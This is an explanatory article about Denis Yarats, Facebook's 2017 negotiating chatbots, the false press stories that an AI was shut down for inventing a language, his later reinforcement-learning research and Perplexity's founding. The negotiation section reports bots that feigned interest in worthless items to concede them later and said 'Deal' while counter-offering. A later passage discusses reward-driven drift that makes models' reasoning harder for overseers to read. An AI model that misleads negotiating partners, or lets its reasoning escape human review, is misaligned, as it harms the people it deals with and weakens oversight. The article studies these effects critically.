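# Denis Yarats, the 2017 "AI invented its own language" stories, and Perplexity

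## How the negotiating chatbots were built, 2016 to June 2017

Denis Yarats is a machine-learning researcher who co-founded the AI search company Perplexity in 2022 and is its chief technology officer. He comes from Homiel, Belarus, and studied mathematics and computer science at the Belarusian State University, according to Nasha Niva's *Forbes Included Two Belarusians in the Top Richest Immigrants in the USA* (2026). He worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing from 2011 to 2013 and on machine learning at the question-and-answer site Quora from 2013 until June 2016, when he joined the laboratory Facebook AI Research (FAIR), according to the dates in The Org's *Denis Yarats*. A year later he and four co-authors published an experiment with chatbots that bargain in English. Press coverage of the experiment led to the false story that Facebook had shut down an AI out of fear.

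The month before, Yarats had co-written a paper on machine translation. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017) used a convolutional network in place of a recurrent one, then the usual tool for turning one string of words into another. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, so it makes poor use of hardware that can do thousands of calculations at once. A convolutional network computes each position from a small window of neighbouring words, processes all the windows together during training, and uses further layers to take in more of the sentence. On a standard English-to-French test, the new model scored 40.51 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), 1.6 points above Google's recurrent system under the same kind of training, and it translated about nine times as fast on a similar graphics processor. About a month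 later, in June, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which scored 41.8 on the same test with less than a sixth of the training computation.

The bargaining bots used neither design. They were small recurrent networks, of the type that the translation team had just beaten.

### The bargaining game

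Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) chose negotiation for *Deal or No Deal?* because it requires both language and strategy, yet its outcome is a number that anyone can check. The five authors did not record who did which part, so none can be credited specifically to Yarats.

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has a private list of what the objects are worth, and the pool totals 10 points on each list. Every object has value for at least one player, and some have value for both, so the two can never both score 10. The players write to each other in free text. When one of them signals that they have a deal, each separately enters the division they think they agreed on, and if the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns, a player may also give up, in which case both score zero.

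To collect example negotiations, the team hired workers in the United States through Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, at 15 cents a dialogue with a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. The workers produced 5,808 dialogues covering 2,236 different combinations of objects and values. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, and four in five ended in agreement. The team kept 252 combinations out of training to test the bots on new situations. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes this work as foundational but finds existing bargaining data sets, including this one, too narrow for a robust test of language models.

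### From imitation to planning

The first step was supervised learning, which means training a model to imitate examples. Each human dialogue was used as two training examples, one from each player's side. The network received six numbers (how many books, hats and balls there were, and what each was worth to that player) and learned to predict the conversation word by word. A second component learned to predict how the items were divided from the finished dialogue. The training data consisted only of the text, the six numbers and the outcome, with no labels marking messages as offers or refusals.

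The imitation model wrote fluent English, but when two copies talked to each other, 76% of their messages matched text in the training data word for word. It also negotiated poorly because it compromised too readily. Lewis and colleagues explained that there are few ways to phrase an acceptance and many ways to phrase a counter-offer, so any particular acceptance tends to be more likely than any particular counter-offer. A model that produces likely messages will therefore accept too often.

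To check how human the wording was, the team used perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Take the probability that the model gave to each word a person actually wrote, average the logarithms, reverse the sign and undo the logarithm:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ) )

Here N is the number of words and p(wᵢ) is the probability of the i-th word. A model that always split its probability evenly among five words, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 5. The imitation model scored 5.47 on the held-out human dialogues. Yarats, whose company is named after the measure, called perplexity "the synonym of entropy" in NYU's *From Research to Real-World Impact* (2025), and explained entropy as the uncertainty a researcher keeps trying to reduce. Perplexity is actually the exponential of an entropy, but the two rise and fall together.

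Reinforcement learning came next: training by trial and error to earn a higher score, called the reward. The team started two agents from the imitation model and let them bargain with each other, a method known as self-play. Agent A went on learning. Agent B stayed frozen, because when both changed their messages drifted away from human language. Over 4,086 simulated conversations, agent A received credit for each of its own words according to the deal at the end. For the word at position t, the credit is

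R(xₜ) = γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

where r is agent A's score in that dialogue, μ is the running average of its scores so far, T is the length of the dialogue and γ is a discount of 0.95. (Lewis and colleagues print the formula with a sum over all of agent A's words in front; this is the term for one word.) In plain language, a word earns credit if the deal turned out better than usual and blame if it turned out worse, and words near the end count for more.

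If an agent scores 8 when its average is 6, the last word gets a credit of 2, and a word twenty places earlier gets 2 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.7. Training then makes each word more probable in that context, in proportion to its credit. If the agent had scored 3, the same words would have become less probable.

The formula contains no term for grammar, sense or honesty, so a clumsy phrase that precedes a good deal gets as much reward as a well-written one. To keep the wording close to English, the team made one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. This largely worked. The model's perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and Lewis and colleagues pointed out that part of the rise might reflect different choices about what to offer rather than worse language.

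The third technique, the rollout, involved no further training. It changed how the bot picked its next message. The model first drafted 10 candidate messages. For each one it simulated the rest of the conversation 5 times, right through to the division of the objects, and worked out the score. Then the bot sent the candidate with the best average. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo had used related methods, and the network could serve as its own simulator because it had learned to predict both players' words from the start. In symbols, the value of a candidate message u is

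R(u) = E[ r(o) · p(o | dialogue) ]

where o is the division at the end of a simulated conversation, r(o) its score for the bot, and p(o | dialogue) the probability the model assigns to that division given everything in the dialogue. The last factor is there because a deal that the two sides record differently is worth nothing.

Planning with rollouts moved the bots further from human habits than reinforcement learning did. The team had each system rank 2,083 real messages by how well they suited a given point in a conversation. The message the person had actually sent ranked, on average, about 522nd for the imitation model, 518th after reinforcement learning, and 844th with rollouts.

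### Books worth nothing

The best-known finding comes from a negotiation over four books, two hats and a ball. The bot, which combined reinforcement learning with rollouts, got 5 points for each hat and nothing for the other items. Its human partner got 1 point for each book, 2 for each hat and 2 for the ball. The bot first offered the ball in exchange for everything else, including the books, which were worth nothing to it. The person refused, writing that the ball would bring them nothing. The bot then asked for only the hats and offered the person the rest. The person accepted, and the bot scored 10 points to the person's 6.

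The bot lost nothing by giving up the books, but it appeared to be making a concession. Lewis and colleagues reported numerous such cases and wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". When Facebook announced the work, it also stressed that no researcher had programmed the tactic.

"Deal or No Deal?" describes deceit as requiring hypotheses about what the other party believes. The designers built no component to form such hypotheses, and they did not test whether the network had learned to form them on its own. The bot compared ten possible messages by the scores at the end of simulated conversations. An opening demand for the books can score well because, in the simulations, giving them up later tends to close the deal. The later concession is therefore, in a thin sense, part of why the program chose the demand, but this does not show that the program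 represented its partner as mistaken about anything.

The only plainly false statement in the exchange came from the person, for whom the ball was worth 2 points. The bot opened with an offer, which is neither true nor false, and then accurately said that it needed the hats.

Others define deception by its effects, regardless of what the deceiver believes. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey that borrows from the study of animal signalling, counts a system as deceptive when it induces false beliefs and benefits from them. An earlier survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2023), lists the bargaining bots as an example and even refers to a "deceptive plan". An effect-based definition suits a program like this much better, and under it Lewis and colleagues' talk of deception is defensible. But the evidence is thinner than the example's fame suggests. They reported no count of the cases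 and no comparison with the imitation model, which might also have opened by asking for nearly everything, as people do. Nor did anyone test whether the person in the example would have rejected the same split if the bot had proposed it at once.

### Results against people

The team tested four versions, first against the imitation model and then against workers on Mechanical Turk. Each pair in the table gives the bot's average score followed by its opponent's.

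| Version | Against the imitation model, all dialogues | Deals reached | Against people, all dialogues | Against people, agreed deals only | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% |
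| Both combined | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning and rollouts each improved the bot's results against another bot, and combining them helped most. Against people, the ranking depends on whether failed negotiations are counted. The combined version averaged 8.0 points in the deals it closed, the highest of the four versions. But it closed only 57.2% of its negotiations, and with failures counted as zero it averaged 4.6, no better than the 4.7 of the original bot, which gave in too easily. By that measure, rollouts without reinforcement learning did best, at 5.2.

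Lewis and colleagues emphasised that the combined version outscored its human partners, by 4.6 to 4.2, but it did so largely by lowering their scores. The two sides together averaged 10.5 points in negotiations with the imitation model and 8.8 in those with the combined version. When people negotiated with each other, each person averaged 6.0 points. Facebook wrote in its announcement that the best bot had matched human negotiators, but left out its 57.2% agreement rate.

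The problem came from the practice partner, agent B, which had learned to continue conversations plausibly, mostly from examples that ended in a deal. It had never learned to protect its own score or show resentment toward an opponent. It tended to give in when agent A kept rewording the same demand, so agent A learned to repeat itself. Rollouts then compounded the error by relying on a similar simulated partner to choose each message. Together, the two techniques gave the highest rate of agreement with the bot and the lowest with people.

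Unlike agent B, many of the workers preferred scoring zero to giving in to a partner who would not budge. Most seem to have believed that the partner was another person. Spite or a sense of fairness may explain their choice. The pay may also explain it, since under the terms of the original data collection, if they still applied, a worker who walked away gave up at most a chance at five cents. Either way, the points in the game did not capture everything that mattered to the human players, and a bot that had practised only on simulations could not learn this. The same limit applies to recent work in which language models bargain only with each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that more capable models realise more of the available value, but its design cannot show when a human buyer would walk away.

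The combined version often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which infuriated its human partners. In the human dialogues, these words usually came at the very end, and the other side rarely kept haggling after them. Lewis and colleagues suggested that the bots had learned this pattern and used the words to get their offers accepted.

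## The "invented its own language" stories and what really happened, 2017 to 2018

A bot that opens with "Deal" and then makes a counter-offer is still writing English, even if it uses that word in a way people don't. The wording moved much further from English in some of the team's early runs, where both agents kept learning and were rewarded only for the deal. Researchers call it language drift when a model's wording moves away from human usage because training rewards only the outcome.

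### How two learners drift

Both agents begin in English, but they pick each word partly at random, so one occasionally produces something odd, such as the same word three times in a row. If the deal turns out well for that agent, training makes all the words it used more likely, including the odd ones. The partner is learning too, and any reply that led to a good score for it also becomes more likely. The next time the odd phrase appears, the partner is therefore more likely to respond in the way that closed the deal, which makes the phrase more effective than before. After thousands of conversations, the pair can have habits that nobody else shares, and the reward does not favor English.

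A frozen partner breaks this loop, because the way it responds to an odd phrase never changes.

Later work supports this account. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) attributes drift to speakers and listeners learning at the same time and adapting to each other, and treats it as a general hazard of self-play rather than something peculiar to language. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) measured it in a translation game where one agent translates French into English and a second translates that English into German. When the pair trained to produce good German, the German improved by 11.32 BLEU points, but the intermediate English got worse by 10.2.

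### What Bob and Alice wrote

The transcript that made the episode famous has twelve messages between agents labelled Bob and Alice. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), republished from The Atlantic, gives it in full. Bob begins with "i can i i everything else" and a row of full stops. Alice answers "balls have zero", followed by "to me" eight times and a final "to". The later messages are much the same.

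Dhruv Batra, one of Yarats's co-authors, thought such strings could work as a crude code. His example, which Snopes reproduces from Fast Company, was that saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, applied the idea to one of Bob's lines, "i i can i i i everything else", reading it as a claim to three items with the rest for Alice. But "i" occurs five times in that line, so Kahn's translation ignores two of them.

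The linguist Mark Liberman was more doubtful. In Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, he compared the exchange to what Google Translate then produced when people fed it nonsense. A network that predicts each word from the previous ones can get stuck repeating itself, because each repetition makes another more likely. Liberman did not object to calling the bots' system a "language" in the loose sense of "machine language", but he doubted that it had the word, phrase and sentence structure of a human language. He called it "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident".

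The transcript gives each reading some support. The number of times Bob writes "i" varies between one, three and five, as it might if the number meant something. Alice's messages look like a loop. She writes "to me" seven or eight times in every one, whether she is assigning "zero" or "a ball". The published game never had more than seven objects in the pool, so if these runs used the same game, eight cannot be a quantity of anything.

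A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a successful deal. That is weak evidence for a code, because a deal requires only that both agents record compatible divisions, and two networks trained together might settle on a default split without exchanging any information. Facebook gave no success rate, and the published transcript lacks the objects, their values and the outcome. Changing the number of times Bob wrote "i" and checking whether Alice then recorded a different division would have given strong evidence either way, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

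### From a blog post to "shut down"

Facebook announced the research on 14 June 2017 in a blog post that *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) credits to Mike Lewis and Batra. The post explained that when both agents learned, "the agents developed their own language for negotiating", so Facebook had frozen one of them to prevent this. Lewis and colleagues had described the problem more drily in their paper as "divergence from human language". The phrase behind the later headlines therefore came from Facebook itself.

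Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic highlighted what she called "a buried line" about the drift, and by 16 June Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) had shared her article with poets. The Next Web's *Facebook’s AI accidentally created its own language* (2017), dated 19 June, includes the transcript and calls it "mostly gibberish". LaFrance published the transcript on 20 June, with Liberman's comments. She reported that the researchers had adjusted their model so they could follow the conversation, and did not mention a panic.

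The next round of coverage began on 14 July, when Mark Wilson wrote about the bots for Fast Company's design site. He quoted Batra's explanation that "There was no reward to sticking to English language" and Lewis's that the team made the change because it wanted bots that could talk to people. The article's introduction was more dramatic. In the lines quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*, the researchers had noticed a new language and "Then they stopped it."

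On 15 July Elon Musk warned a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation and needed regulation before it was too late. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called such doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" on 24 July, and Musk replied the next day that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Their dispute made a story about a frightening AI at Facebook more newsworthy.

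In *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI*, Sneha (2017) traced the false version's spread through the Indian press. The website Inquisitr published its story on 29 July, Tech Times linked to Inquisitr on 30 July, the Indian wire agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. IANS also wrongly dated the incident to a few days after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg, when it had happened before 14 June.

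On 31 July TechSpective (2017) reported that Facebook had shut down an AI engine after developers found that it had created its own language. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) still makes a similar claim in its headline, though the newspaper later amended the text to deny that the researchers had acted out of fear. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking* repeated a warning from the robotics professor Kevin Warwick that such behaviour "could be lethal" in military bots. Facebook's bots could send text and record how to divide some books, hats and balls.

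### The corrections

Corrections appeared almost at once. McKay (2017) set out the facts in Gizmodo on 31 July, in *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*. Batra posted on Facebook the same day, after returning from a conference to find his feeds full of doomsday articles. He called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", according to Netimperative's *Facebook seeks to calm AI fears after bots ‘invent own language’* (2017). He argued that if changing an experiment's parameters counted as shutting down AI, then every AI researcher did so whenever they killed a job on a machine. On 1 August The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) quoted two outside researchers. Ryan Lowe, an intern at OpenAI, called the drift a "very general phenomenon", and Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University compared the bots' sentience to that of a bowl of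 noodles. Lipton also partly blamed corporate laboratories that promote their results too aggressively.

Lewis gave the clearest account in his reply to Snopes. In some initial experiments with the agents, he wrote, "we only reward them for achieving their goal, not for using good English", and after thousands of conversations they were using words in ways people would not. The team stopped those experiments and used established techniques to keep the agents using English. Lewis wrote that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down."

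The drift from English was real, and the researchers did stop the runs in which it occurred, but the reports of panic and a closed project were false. Wilson, whose article the later stories drew on, told Sneha he understood that the bots had been reprogrammed, which he said probably did mean shutting them down for a moment. Some of the better coverage also contained a smaller error. Wilson wrote of a programming mistake and The Register of a software bug, but by Lewis's account the software had done what it was rewarded for, which did not include using English.

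Yarats barely appears in the coverage. Journalists quoted Lewis and Batra, and Netimperative named Yarats only in a list of the paper's authors. When the subject came up again in February 2026, after AI agents on the social network Moltbook had seemed to ask for private channels, Batra told Kahn that he felt he was watching "that same movie play out over and over again". There is no known comment by Yarats on the 2017 stories, though he may have mentioned them in one of his interviews as Perplexity's co-founder.

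### Deciding what to say before how to say it

Yarats did publish a technical answer. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (2018), which credits Yarats and Lewis equally, returned to the bargaining game and to a weakness in the earlier network. The same parameters had determined both what the bot proposed and how it phrased the proposal, so reinforcement learning meant to improve the proposals also altered the phrasing.

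The new model splits the job. For each combination of objects it learns 50 message meanings, and it writes a message in two steps, first choosing a meaning and then putting it into words. The probability of a message x is a sum over the possible meanings z:

p(x) = Σ p(x | z, dialogue so far) · p(z | objects, values, dialogue so far)

The first factor is the wording and the second is the choice of meaning. Reinforcement learning changes only the choice of meaning and leaves the wording component as it was after training on human dialogues. Rewarding a good deal therefore cannot make a strange sentence more probable for a given meaning.

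The model learns the 50 meanings during training, without hand labelling. For each message, it tries every meaning and keeps the one that best predicts the reply and the deal the players are heading for. The message's own words do not count towards this prediction, so the model groups messages by their effect rather than their wording. With two books, a hat and two balls on the table, one group contained both a request for the hat and a book, and a refusal to give up the hat combined with an offer of one book and both balls. The two messages share little wording but propose the same division.

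The split also helped with rollouts. In the older design, ten candidate messages might be ten ways of making the same offer. The new model could draw each candidate from a different meaning, so the simulations compared real alternatives.

Yarats and Lewis then ran 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, pairing people at random with one of the models or with another person. The human players rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

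| Version | Score, older design | Score, new design | Language, older design | Language, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.30 | 5.42 | 3.56 | 3.68 |
| With reinforcement learning | 6.01 | 6.26 | 3.52 | 3.60 |
| With rollouts | 6.99 | 7.45 | 3.43 | 3.55 |

People paired with people scored 6.64 and rated each other's language 3.85. The new design beat the older one in every comparison, and with rollouts it averaged 7.45 points to the older design's 6.99. Yarats and Lewis did not report how many of these negotiations ended in a deal, which had been the weak point of the most aggressive bot in 2017. The 6.99 is close to what bots using rollouts had scored the year before when only agreed deals were counted, so the 2018 scores may also exclude negotiations that ended without a deal.

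The human ratings are also poor evidence that the split prevents drift, since reinforcement learning lowered them by 0.08 in the new design and by 0.04 in the old. The evidence that it does comes from dialogues between bots. In these, reinforcement learning on all the parameters could reach high rewards only with worse perplexity on human messages, while tuning only the choice of meaning raised the reward and kept the language human-like. Repetition fell too. A bot trained in roughly the 2017 manner sent the same message more than once in 12% of dialogues, and the new one did so in 1%. This count includes only exact repeats, whereas the complaint in 2017 was about bots that kept rephrasing a demand. The versions with rollouts also still announced agreement while proposing a different deal.

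Even with the wording frozen, the agents' use of language can still change in one way. An agent could learn to use a normal sentence when no person would, and a partner that was also learning could adapt to it. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* calls this pragmatic drift and treats it as the most severe kind of change.

### The same question in reasoning models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train large language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. The reward usually depends on the answer, so the reasoning can drift away from ordinary English, as Bob's and Alice's messages did.

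*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a clear case. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a first model, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. The reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, the model that Perplexity later modified, DeepSeek began with thousands of readable examples and added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. If 180 of 200 words are English, the extra reward is 0.9. The language reward made the model perform slightly worse, but DeepSeek accepted this to get text that people prefer to read. The reward does not measure whether the words make sense together, so Bob's "i can i i everything else" would have earned the full amount because every word is English.

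The most direct study of the question is recent. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as the distance between human language and a model's output:

drift = E[ KL( human text ‖ model text ) ]

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence grows as the model gives lower probability to what people would write, so it is close to a theoretical version of the perplexity check from 2017. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on outcomes alone sets no upper limit on drift, while imitation does. The proof shows that drift can grow without limit, but not that it usually will.

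To see what does happen, they trained three models on school mathematics problems, by imitation and by reinforcement learning. They cut each piece of written reasoning short at ten points and asked other models to guess the answer it was leading to. Reinforcement learning made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma harder to follow than imitation did, but had almost no such effect on Qwen, probably because Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3% and had to find new methods. Separate runs of the same model also drifted in different directions, so copies trained on the same problems had trouble following one another's reasoning. These results come from very small models, with other models as the readers, and the reasoning was still far from gibberish.

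Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and they conclude that reasoning may have to become less readable as models improve. The theorem doesn't fully support that conclusion, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. It goes to infinity when a model becomes certain of the right answer, even if every line of its reasoning is plain English. They acknowledge that the answers alone can produce this effect, but argue that if a model gives correct answers after reasoning that leads people to wrong ones, the meaning of that reasoning has changed.

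These models can drift for the same reason the 2017 bots did, because the reward ignores wording. But a reasoning model writes notes for its own use rather than learning alongside a partner, so its drift isn't a private code between agents. FAIR cared about drift because it wanted bots that could talk to people, whereas researchers now want to read a model's reasoning to check what it is doing. Kahn points out that the two problems could occur together if future agents learn continuously while working with one another.

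*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes a remedy in which a stronger model trains alongside a weaker one whose parameters stay frozen. The weaker model can take over the reasoning at any word boundary, and the reward falls if it cannot continue sensibly from what the stronger model has written. This kept the stronger model's word choices closer to those of the weaker one. FAIR's frozen agent B served a similar purpose in 2017, but it only answered agent A's messages and never had to finish them.

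## From reinforcement learning research to a search engine that cites its sources, 2019 to 2024

While working at FAIR, Yarats also did doctoral research at New York University (NYU), where he tried to make robots learn faster from camera images. These robots have to work out the few things that matter, such as the angle of a knee, from the images alone. FAIR's bargaining bots, by contrast, had received an exact description of their situation in six numbers.

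### Learning from pixels

In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) first compared how well the same algorithm learned from exact positions and speeds and from images. They trained it both ways on six simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where a run can score at most 1,000. After 1,000 practice runs, a two-legged walker scored 974 from exact data and 33 from images. The exact data consisted of 24 numbers. The images consisted of 63,504 numbers, from three small consecutive colour frames that let the agent judge speed.

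The algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), has two parts. A critic estimates how much reward will follow an action, and an actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. When the input is an image, both depend on an encoder, a convolutional network that condenses the picture into 50 numbers. The encoder holds over 90% of the agent's parameters. The reward is only a single number per step, which gives the encoder very little to learn from.

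The team's method, SAC-AE, gives the encoder a second task that needs no reward. A decoder redraws the image from the 50 numbers, and its errors in each pixel help correct the encoder. Other researchers had tried this and found the training unstable. Yarats and colleagues traced the instability to the random noise that the usual kind of encoder added to its output, and to the actor's updates, which kept changing the encoder that the critic also relied on. They removed the noise and let only the critic and the redrawing task adjust the encoder. SAC-AE then matched the best methods of the time on the six tasks. When the team added coloured balls bouncing around in the background, it did much better than methods that predict future images.

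An encoder can still become good at redrawing images without helping much with controlling a body. Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) dropped the redrawing in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*. They had noticed that SAC, when learning from images, did worse with larger encoders, across designs from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. This is a sign of overfitting, because a large network can memorise the limited set of images it has seen without learning what they have in common.

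Their method, DrQ, uses a remedy from image recognition. Each time the agent trains on a stored 84-by-84-pixel image, DrQ pads each side with four pixels that repeat the edge, then cuts out a random 84-by-84 window. This shifts the scene by up to four pixels in each direction, so one stored image can appear in 81 positions. Such a small shift doesn't change the best action, but mirroring the image might, because a walker would then seem to face the other way.

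DrQ also uses the shifts to steady the critic. The critic learns by moving its estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next situation. DrQ averages that second part over K shifted copies of the next image:

y = r + γ · (1/K) · Σ Q(f(s′, νₖ), aₖ)

Here r is the reward, γ the discount on later rewards, and f(s′, νₖ) the next image s′ shifted by a random amount νₖ. Q is the critic's estimate for that copy and the action aₖ the actor picks for it. The team used two copies. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.99 and the critic's estimates for the two copies are 50 and 54. The estimates average 52, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 52, or 52.48. With a single copy it would be 50.50 or 54.46, depending on the shift. The critic then moves its estimates for two shifted copies of the current image towards the same target, and so learns to ignore the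 shift.

The table gives average scores after 100,000 and 500,000 simulated steps, as Kostrikov and colleagues reported them. "Exact data" means SAC trained on positions and speeds.

| Task | SAC-AE, 100,000 | DrQ, 100,000 | Exact data, 100,000 | SAC-AE, 500,000 | DrQ, 500,000 | Exact data, 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spin an object with a finger | 747 | 901 | 672 | 914 | 938 | 927 |
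| Swing up a pole on a cart | 276 | 759 | 812 | 730 | 868 | 870 |
| Reach a target | 225 | 601 | 919 | 601 | 942 | 975 |
| Run (cheetah) | 252 | 344 | 228 | 544 | 660 | 772 |
| Walk (two legs) | 395 | 612 | 604 | 858 | 921 | 964 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 338 | 913 | 957 | 810 | 963 | 979 |

DrQ beat SAC-AE on every task, and by 500,000 steps it had closed most of the gap with agents trained on exact data. It led those agents early on three tasks, but this is weaker evidence of an advantage because scores at that stage varied widely from run to run.

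Yarats, Fergus and colleagues described a second version, DrQ-v2, in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* in July 2021. It replaced SAC with a simpler algorithm, counted rewards over several steps at a time and stored ten times as much experience. It was the first model-free method (one that does not learn to predict its surroundings) to make a simulated humanoid walk from images alone. DreamerV2, which does learn such predictions, had done this earlier, but DrQ-v2 matched its results in a quarter of the training time. Most tasks took about eight hours on one graphics processor. Many later methods adopted its design, which *V-Simba* (2026) calls the "de facto architecture" of the field while trying to improve on its small encoder.

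### Exploring before there is a task

DrQ learns one task at a time, and what its encoder learns depends on that task's reward. In three more papers, Yarats and his co-authors studied what an agent can learn before anyone gives it a task.

An agent needs varied experience to train a good encoder, but without a good encoder it cannot tell which situations are new. Proto-RL, the method of Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations*, trains both together. The encoder groups images around 512 reference points, called prototypes, and the agent earns an artificial reward for novelty:

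novelty reward = ‖ z − NNₖ(z) ‖

In this formula, z is the encoder's description of the new situation, and NNₖ(z) is the k-th closest description in a sample of past experience. The reward increases with the distance between them. The sample contains equal numbers of descriptions from each prototype's group. A purely random sample might contain nothing from a place the agent had just discovered, and the agent would then keep earning large rewards for returning there.

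The agent explored for 500,000 steps without a task, then trained on one for another 500,000. It beat DrQ in six of eight environments, even though DrQ had trained on the task for the full million steps.

Several groups had proposed methods of this kind, but each tested its method differently. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark that compared eight of them using the same base algorithm and the same 12 tasks, four each for a walker, a four-legged body and a robot arm. An agent could explore for up to two million steps and then had 100,000 to learn a task. To solve the benchmark, it had to match an agent that had trained on the task for two million steps. No method did, and the best reached 40% to 70% of that level. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer exploration brought no improvement or made the results worse. Proto-RL was among the leaders when agents had exact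 data, but an older curiosity method did best from images. *URLB* also warned that agents trained without a task reward might develop behaviour "not aligned with human intent" and harm themselves or their surroundings.

URLB was used to evaluate exploration methods by the agents they produced, while ExORL keeps only the data they collect. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) had nine exploration methods, including purely random movement, collect a million steps each without any reward. They then computed the reward that each step would have earned in a given task and trained new agents on these records alone. The same recording of a walker could therefore be used to train agents to stand, walk or run.

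Learning from fixed records usually calls for special algorithms that avoid actions the records do not cover, because the critic's estimates for those actions can be badly wrong. With ExORL's varied data, a standard algorithm without these precautions usually did better than three specialised ones. Over four walker tasks, it also scored 106% higher on average with exploratory data than with data from an agent that had only learned to stand. For the robot arm, however, random movement produced better data than any of the exploration methods, which sent the arm to useless positions. The approach also works only where someone can compute the reward afterwards, which is easy in a simulator.

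### From overlapping papers to a company

Yarats met Aravind Srinivas, now Perplexity's chief executive, because they had published nearly the same result. In Unusual Ventures' *Perplexity’s product-market fit journey* (2024), Yarats dates this to the middle of 2020, and NYU puts the papers two days apart. Neither account names the papers, but the obvious match for DrQ is *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which lists Srinivas last of six authors. Laskin, Lee and colleagues also trained standard algorithms on altered images, found that shifting and cropping worked best, and called DrQ concurrent and independent work. Both papers appeared in April 2020. NYU describes their shared subject as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits neither paper, since both took their rewards from a simulator.

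The twin method did not average the critic's estimates. After 100,000 steps it scored higher than DrQ on three of the six tasks above and lower on the other three, so most of DrQ's improvement probably came from the shifts, though Kostrikov and colleagues found that averaging helped in their own tests.

Yarats then spent time at Berkeley with Srinivas and his adviser. In about June 2022, Yarats left Meta (Facebook's new name) and Srinivas left OpenAI. It is unclear whether Yarats finished his doctorate. NYU's student newspaper, WSN, reports that he left the programme early to start the company, while NYU's profile lists him under "Alumni" but mentions no degree. Neither mentions a dissertation, though he could have submitted one after leaving.

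The third member of the group was Johnny Ho, a former colleague of Yarats at Quora who had won the world programming olympiad for school students. Yarats told Unusual Ventures that they wanted to build a search engine but did not think anyone would fund one. So they started with a tool that used an OpenAI model to turn plain questions into SQL, a database query language. To demonstrate it, they filled a database with Twitter data, so that a user could ask how many of Elon Musk's followers had more than a million followers themselves. The demonstration persuaded Yann LeCun, the NYU professor and Meta scientist, to invest.

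By October 2022 the team also had a Slack bot that searched for information and answered with citations. They used it for subjects they knew little about, such as health insurance for their employees. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, and people soon complained that it made things up and gave no sources. The team turned the bot into a website in two days and posted it on Twitter, by Yarats's account as a joke. The site was slow and worked badly, but traffic grew over the holidays, and in January 2023 they dropped four months of database work in favor of web search. Refactoring's *How Perplexity Works* gives a slightly different account, in which the founders turned to the web because they saw that it was useful to more people. By April 2024 Perplexity had over 10 million monthly users.

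The company started with another firm's search results and OpenAI's models, and replaced parts of both over time. Yarats defended this order, arguing that building a model first would have meant spending heavily before knowing whether anyone wanted the product, and that users' questions later supplied training data.

### How a question becomes a cited answer

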